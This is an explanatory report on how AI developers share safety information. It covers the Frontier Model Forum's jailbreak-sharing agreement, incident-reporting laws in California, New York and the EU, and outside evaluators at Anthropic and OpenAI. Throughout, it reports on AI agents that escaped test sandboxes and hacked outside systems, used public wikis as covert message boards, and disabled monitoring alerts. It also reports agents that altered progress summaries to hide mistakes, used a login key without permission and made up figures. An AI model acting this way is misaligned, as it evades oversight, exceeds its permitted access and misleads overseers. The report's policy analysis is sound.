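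An INPO for AI would also need a regulator behind it. Peach Bottom's owner gave in after the NRC had closed its plant, but AI developers have no operating licence for a specialist regulator with its own inspectors to revoke. *Changing Business as Usual* gives a warning from finance. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation the weakest when no independent body certifies the companies' claims, though it accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve the rating.

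Competition may do less harm to a reporting system like aviation's. Airlines compete for the same passengers, yet their pilots report hazards that help competitors, because a report about a confusing runway reveals nothing of commercial value. A warning that a certain software package lets models out of a sandbox is similar. It is harder to know what to offer the person reporting. Pilots who report get protection from losing their licence. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, so immunity from a regulator would not help them much. A copy of the aviation system would have to protect reporters from their own companies and send their reports to a trusted recipient without the power to punish, perhaps a public testing body such as AISI.

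AI developers have so far preferred to exchange information at the company level. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites aviation and nuclear energy as examples to learn from and favours voluntary channels for reporting near misses. Trout thinks the Forum could be the beginnings of an AI equivalent of INPO, but with "a very long way to go".

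## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share safety information

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to warn one another about certain dangers in their most capable models. This information sharing is ongoing and voluntary, so no member is required to report anything. According to the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and what legal protection they needed.

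### What members can share

Members can tell each other about flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a repeatable way of getting a model past its safeguards) or a method of corrupting training data. They can also share information about threats, such as the methods of a group trying to break into a model, and about "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Examples include helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems and acting autonomously.

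These categories leave out some of the main lessons of 2026. The ability of OpenAI's agents to organise an attack would probably count as a capability of concern. But Irregular's open internet connection was a fault in a test machine, not in a model, so it fits the categories only loosely. OpenAI's failure to get a warning to someone who could stop the run doesn't fit any of them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in the member's own systems. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to train its own model to resist similar attacks, but it may not use the information to make its product more attractive.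 That limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns what a rival's model can do will still know it when planning the next model.

The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't publicly explain how it checks that members respect these limits, or what happens if one breaks them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities in the first year. The forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for questions about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

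### How a jailbreak would travel

Suppose a researcher at Microsoft finds a series of prompts that gets several companies' models to write attack code. Microsoft may share the prompts with the other five member companies but doesn't have to. If it does, their safety teams can try the prompts on their own models, add them to future tests and build filters against them. None of the agreement's nine permitted uses clearly allows those teams to pass the prompts on to another company.

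xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore hear nothing through the forum, even if the same prompts worked on their models. Neither would a hospital that had built a product on a member's model, although the member could still protect the hospital by fixing the model. A university group running its own copy of an open-weight model would have no such protection. These outsiders would have to wait for Microsoft to contact them or publish its finding.

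In June 2026, the forum's agreement evidently did not keep concerns about a real bypass between the two members involved, Amazon and Anthropic. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* recounts press reports that Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon then took its concerns to senior US officials, possibly because the government had asked for its opinion of the model. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, but the Commerce Department imposed export controls and the model went offline. Amazon may also have warned Anthropic through the forum, though the article doesn't mention it.

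Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In November the Frontier Model Forum published a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much hacking ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

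Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each score runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets 0 for added ability if it only helps an attacker do what existing tools can already do, and 3 for ease of use if a novice can use it with little effort. The scale closely resembles one that Anthropic proposed in July, after the Fable 5 dispute.

The scale could help a member decide which of several warnings to deal with first. It is also public, so companies outside the forum can use it to score jailbreaks they find. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the first version. The forum has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores.

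### The forum during the summer of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has not announced a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director named the same six member companies when he testified to Congress on June 4, 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The forum's *Publications* page, which covers its work up to that summer, lists nothing about the breaches at Hugging Face or in Irregular's tests.

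Forum members may have discussed the breaches privately, but the warnings that outsiders can trace did not go through the Forum. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Irregular told OpenAI about its own fault. Hugging Face, the company that most needed a warning in July, was not a member.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the members have since begun to plan a separate organisation for safety standards, which they want to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerages regulate themselves (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), although FINRA answers to a federal regulator.

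### Why the forum keeps the exchange small

The forum argues that companies share candidly only when they trust the recipients. A developer that describes a weakness in its model gives competitors something they could use against it, and it may also worry about lawsuits or penalties. The forum expects companies would share less if taking part could trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

A narrow scope is also supposed to make the exchange more useful. Engineers can act on a few specific warnings, but many general ones would hide the important items. The forum started with its own members because it considers them the frontier companies and the most directly involved in building the defences. Some of the material is also too dangerous to publish, since a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

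These are good reasons not to broadcast jailbreaks, but they don't justify withholding them from other developers that could keep them secret. Longterm Wiki reproduces the forum's original membership criteria, which require a company to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. A careless developer would fail the safety requirement, although its users may most need the warning. The forum could send such a company a specific fix without giving it access to everything else.

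In February 2026 the forum announced plans to pilot sharing safety information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it said it would also explore sharing with governments and would distribute more safety tools across the industry. It has not named any outside company that has joined the pilot.

### Whether sharing has made models safer

The forum wrote in May that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It has not published an example that outsiders could check, such as a jailbreak that stopped working on one member's model after another member reported it. It also has not published the number of warnings sent or the share that led to a fix, though these totals would reveal little to an attacker.

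Tests by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, suggest that the members' defences were still far apart more than a year into the agreement. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on four leading models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

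| Model | Member of the forum | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | No (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |

These techniques were public, so Google could have learned of them without the forum. Its situation was closer to that of Cedar, the invented developer that had heard of a fault and not fixed it, although Google may have tried defences that didn't work. The test shows that a forum member's model can still be vulnerable to known attacks, but not what the agreement achieved, since Gemini might have done even worse without it.

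Another weakness is that a member can benefit without contributing. Suppose each of the six has an independent 20% chance of finding a particular jailbreak before attackers do. If all six share what they find, each has about a 74% chance of learning of it in time. If one member keeps its findings to itself, it still has a 74% chance, but the figure for the other five falls to 67%. The others could stop sharing with that member, but they would have trouble noticing that it had withheld anything.

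The forum is also poorly placed to criticise its members. It describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit, and a frank account of ignored warnings would embarrass the companies that support it. It does more than speak for its members, since it has a policy against lobbying and has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. But it has nothing like the nuclear industry's peer inspections.

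### Using the channel against copying

Members seem to find sharing easier when it also protects their business. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect adversarial distillation, or training on their models' outputs without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carries the report, says OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. According to an unnamed source, US officials have estimated that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

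There is a safety argument for this use. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and Meserole warned Congress that attackers could use such a copy freely if its maker published it. Unauthorised access to a model also fits the agreement's category of threats. But the same exchange helps three companies hold back cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns safety. Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular.

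### Why agreeing on safety can break antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which means examining their actual effects on competition.

A safety measure can restrain trade because it often has a downside for customers. Suppose four developers each want to spend three more months testing a new model. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to the other three, which pressures it to test efficiently. If all four agree to wait, customers have no alternative and that pressure disappears. To customers, this looks the same as an agreement to delay products for profit.

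Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

Exchanging jailbreaks carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, but treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and investment in training as riskier. The forum's "capabilities of concern" could therefore be its riskiest category, because competitors who are warned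 about what an unreleased model can do also learn what its developer is about to sell.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Companies also have less official advice than they once did. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission began asking in February 2026 what should replace them (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

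ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market. That would help small developers, but the forum's six members would probably exceed the limit.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows the legal risk. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow its development of more capable models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four developers in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

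Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence of earlier coordination, they point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

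The case may depend on whether the executives made an agreement or only expressed the same opinion in public. It concerns the pace of development, not the forum's exchange of jailbreaks, but it could still make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

### A waiver or clearer guidance

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, replied that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Amodei and Lehane may have had different conversations in mind, since discussing a vulnerability needs much less protection than agreeing when to train the next model.

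FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

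Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven experts. Four favour official guidance without an exemption, two reject an exemption without asking for guidance, and one would accept either guidance or an exemption.

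One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Another expected an exemption written by Congress to become outdated as the technology changed, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The same expert feared that accepting safety as an excuse for reduced competition would encourage companies to cite other social goals too. Only a few answers are quoted and the Chamber chose the panel, but current and former antitrust officials have taken a similar position.

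Guidance shows companies what the agencies intend to enforce, and a court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers can still sue. A company can get more specific advice by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

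## Laws that require developers to report incidents

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires AI developers to tell an authority about certain serious incidents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings voluntarily, but these laws require a report whenever an event meets a set definition. So far, the definitions have mattered more than the reporting deadlines. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico, that none of the summer's AI break-ins triggered California's law.

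### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
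- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Only the deception clause can therefore cover an event in which nobody is harmed, and it doesn't apply if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

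New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this version adopts some of California's key definitions but shortens the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, lawmakers dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. California's SB 53, by contrast, bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

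The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the reporting duty and gives specific deadlines. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act.

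| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Largely follows California | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
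| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Near misses | Only under the deception clause | Probably the same | No general duty |
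| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Passed on to other developers | No; yearly anonymised summary | No; yearly report by a new state office | No |

For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The law firm O'Melveny describes California's fines as applying to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but apparently can't be fined for failing to do so.

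California and New York both let regulators accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* mentions this power in New York's RAISE Act. California's SB 53 requires the federal standard to be at least roughly as strict as the state's. If Congress passed such a standard, a developer might need to file one report instead of two.

### One break-in under all three laws

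Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model in a hacking test has entered an outside company's customer database. The model read a few hundred rows and left. Nobody was hurt, the clean-up cost $200,000, and the model did not try to hide what it had done.

The developer would not have to report the incident to California. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the state's list of dangerous conduct, but the damage would have to be thousands of times greater to require a report. The developer probably would not have to report it to New York either.

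Under the EU code, which counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, the developer would have until March 6 to report. It could still argue that a break-in with so little damage isn't serious, or that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model that is not yet on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, though not testing in real-world conditions, and that experts therefore think it doesn't apply to the summer's incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

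Suppose the model had also disabled a monitoring alert so that it could continue. The deception clause might then apply, if the developer concluded that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's deadline would be March 4 and California's March 16.

Other developers would learn almost nothing from these reports. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, exempts them from public-records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include companies. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. A report filed in March 2027 might not appear in it until January 2028, and an engineer at another company could not work out what to check from a line such as "two incidents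 of deception".

### Why California heard nothing about the Hugging Face breach

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The office told the site that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

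California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident mainly because it caused no death, injury or enormous damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation designed to produce it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

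The deception clause was the closest fit, and the official spoke before much of the relevant evidence was public. Later in August, METR reported small-scale fakery in the agents' records. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use, outside any evaluation, had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, which sounds much more like what the clause describes. Even so, the developer first judges whether the risk has increased enough to require a report, and if it decides the risk hasn't, the state receives nothing to review.

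State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The incidents developers would have had to report under that bill included those in which a model demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm by acting without a user's request, so a developer might have had to report before anyone suffered serious harm. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

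OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposes that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would extend the monitoring to near misses. However, monitoring alone would not inform anyone outside the company, and the proposal would not cover agents that misuse a public website without accessing confidential data.

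California officials may have little evidence of how well the current law works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that lets the state gather evidence while the technology changes, but conclude that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Members of the public can also use the Cal OES portal that developers use, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report an incident that the developer had no duty to report.

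OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Shortly afterward, on August 2, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office first used them on August 29, when it sent formal requests for information on safety, outside evaluations and monitoring to developers it has not named. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers let European regulators investigate an incident without first deciding whether the company should have reported it.

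### How long disclosure has taken

Several incidents that same summer show what happens when companies decide for themselves when to disclose. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The three reporting laws would not have helped Australia much, because under them developers report to the enforcing authorities and not to the organisation whose system a model has entered.

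OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and chose not to disclose it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside investigators attributed 14,666 edits, made on 4,584 pages between May 11 and July 2, to 3,103 agents. The agents used the site to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for agents that came later. Some also tried to exploit its security flaws. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

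According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI's explanation was that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This may be legally reasonable, since the harm to a disused website was slight, but another developer could have learned from it in May that agents told to work separately may use public websites as message boards. That developer could then have searched its own logs for the same behaviour two months before the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* recounts that Reuters later found OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites in this way, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. NDTV adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had reported them.

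OpenAI described formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, for the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). (The institute found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.) But in June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue despite an alert. A law whose reporting deadline starts at "discovery" has the same weakness if the people who see the warning don't recognise what it means.

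The security company Manifold Security has a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

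The 70 days can't be compared with a legal deadline because Manifold counts from when the agent acts, while California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that found a problem on day 60 and announced it on day 70 would have met California's 15-day limit. The ledger also contains only incidents that became public, so it leaves out any that companies kept private. The missing details may be a bigger problem for other developers than the delay, because a company can't tell whether a fault affects its own models without knowing the cause.

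### OpenAI's schedule for publishing misbehaviour

OpenAI has since tried to make its disclosures more regular. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six cases. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) because it had often waited until it had several cases to publish together.

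Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no deadline for large investigations, which may involve notifying outside organisations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been a large investigation. The framework therefore sets the tightest deadlines for the cases that matter least to outsiders, although complex cases take longer to understand and OpenAI could still publish a preliminary account.

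Even so, this would be much faster than before. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published the most recent of the six cases 38 days after finding it, another after 69 days, and at least two after 114 days. In one of the 114-day cases, a model used someone's exposed login key without permission to look up a county's earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up.

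Some of the cases are detailed enough for another developer to act on. Models working on long tasks write summaries of their progress and use them to continue. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to ignore its normal limits. GPT-5.6 Sol had also altered summaries during training to hide mistakes. Any company whose models use such summaries can search them for instructions that no person wrote. OpenAI says it will publish cases even before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which lets other developers look for the same problem in the meantime.

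Fortune had counted 19 published cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. OpenAI warns that these cases do not show how often its models misbehave. The company also chooses which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished ones are milder or worse.

### California sues under older laws

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety.

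International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public reports had not made this figure clear. It had published 19 cases a month earlier, though the two figures may not count the same things, and the 80 are not all cyberattacks. Attorney General Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. The power to demand records appears to have produced a fuller count than voluntary publication did.

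California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. 80 losses of control would cost a defendant $200,000 if the court counted each one as a single violation. The state's other demands could matter far more. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. It pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Similar incidents at other developers suggest that a ruling could affect them all, but don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

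### Amodei's plan for a federal law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes one for frontier developers. It would require them to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block a risky training run. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

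Most of this plan would apply before an incident and reporting laws apply afterwards, but the two could work together. A 60-day wait is shorter than the median delay in Manifold's ledger, so at least half of the ledger's incidents would not have become public by the time the wait ended. If developers had to report to the government within days, officials could use the wait to examine what had gone wrong before the stronger model started work on its successor.

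David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. There are grounds for suspicion here, because Anthropic can afford large safety teams and already has evaluators on site, while a new competitor might struggle to pay for either. A government that can block training runs could also come to rely on the leading companies' advice about which runs to block.

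One reply is that the plan covers only frontier developers, including Anthropic, and that whoever has just built a much stronger model would have to wait. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California did when it limited some of SB 53's duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These points answer part of the objection, but a start-up that reaches the frontier would still face the full burden just as it began to compete.

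The objection that regulation keeps competitors out of the market is much weaker against incident reporting than against requiring permission to train. Under SB 53, a report only has to include the date, a short description of the event, why it qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company with ten employees could write that in an afternoon.

In practice, American law cannot make a Chinese developer report to an American authority if the company does no business in the US. The US has proposed a disclosure channel with China, which could help when a fault lies in something developers in both countries use, such as a software package or an open-weight model. But if warnings went only to the two governments, they might not reach the engineers who needed them.

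### Whether a duty to report makes companies less candid

Companies that expect a report to be used against them may write less, investigate less or bring in lawyers sooner. California's lawsuit gives them reason to expect this, because Bonta's complaint cites both OpenAI's announcement that its agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had less to cite against a competitor that had published neither.

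But OpenAI made those disclosures voluntarily, so keeping reporting voluntary does not remove the danger. Companies are deterred by what officials and plaintiffs may do with the information. Aviation deals with this by giving people who promptly report an honest mistake some protection from punishment. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but its reporting section does not shield companies that file them from enforcement.

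A very broad duty to report would also produce too many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. That definition is useful for learning but could cover an enormous amount of model behaviour. Anthropic's first scan of its records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. An agency that received even a small fraction of these would have trouble finding the few that mattered, and a company might reasonably spend its time fixing problems instead of reporting them.

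The events of 2026 further weakened the case for letting companies decide whether to report incidents. OpenAI knew about the wiki but did not disclose it, Australia waited months for news of its own portal, and Google confirmed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked. California already requires companies to disclose breaches of their data, as KQED points out, so a company attacked by an AI agent may have to disclose the attack even though the agent's developer does not.

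A short mandatory notice would fix much of this without requiring a full investigation within a few days. The law could require developers to tell the victim and a regulator whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare portal and the incidents at Irregular, and it would have produced dozens of reports rather than millions. Developers could later report near misses and detailed causes through a protected voluntary channel, since companies can most easily leave out or water down that information. The agency would also need staff to remove the company's name and send the technical details to other developers, as NASA does for airlines.

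## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Incident-reporting laws depend on developers recognising their own incidents. An evaluator working inside a company can look for incidents its staff missed or chose not to report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic gave one group that access in October, but the four groups OpenAI announced in November have much less.

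### METR's terms at Anthropic

Six METR staff now have desks and laptops at Anthropic and about the same access to its internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions.

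Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions to METR's access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share details when a question depends on them.

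METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic seems to have accepted these terms late. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

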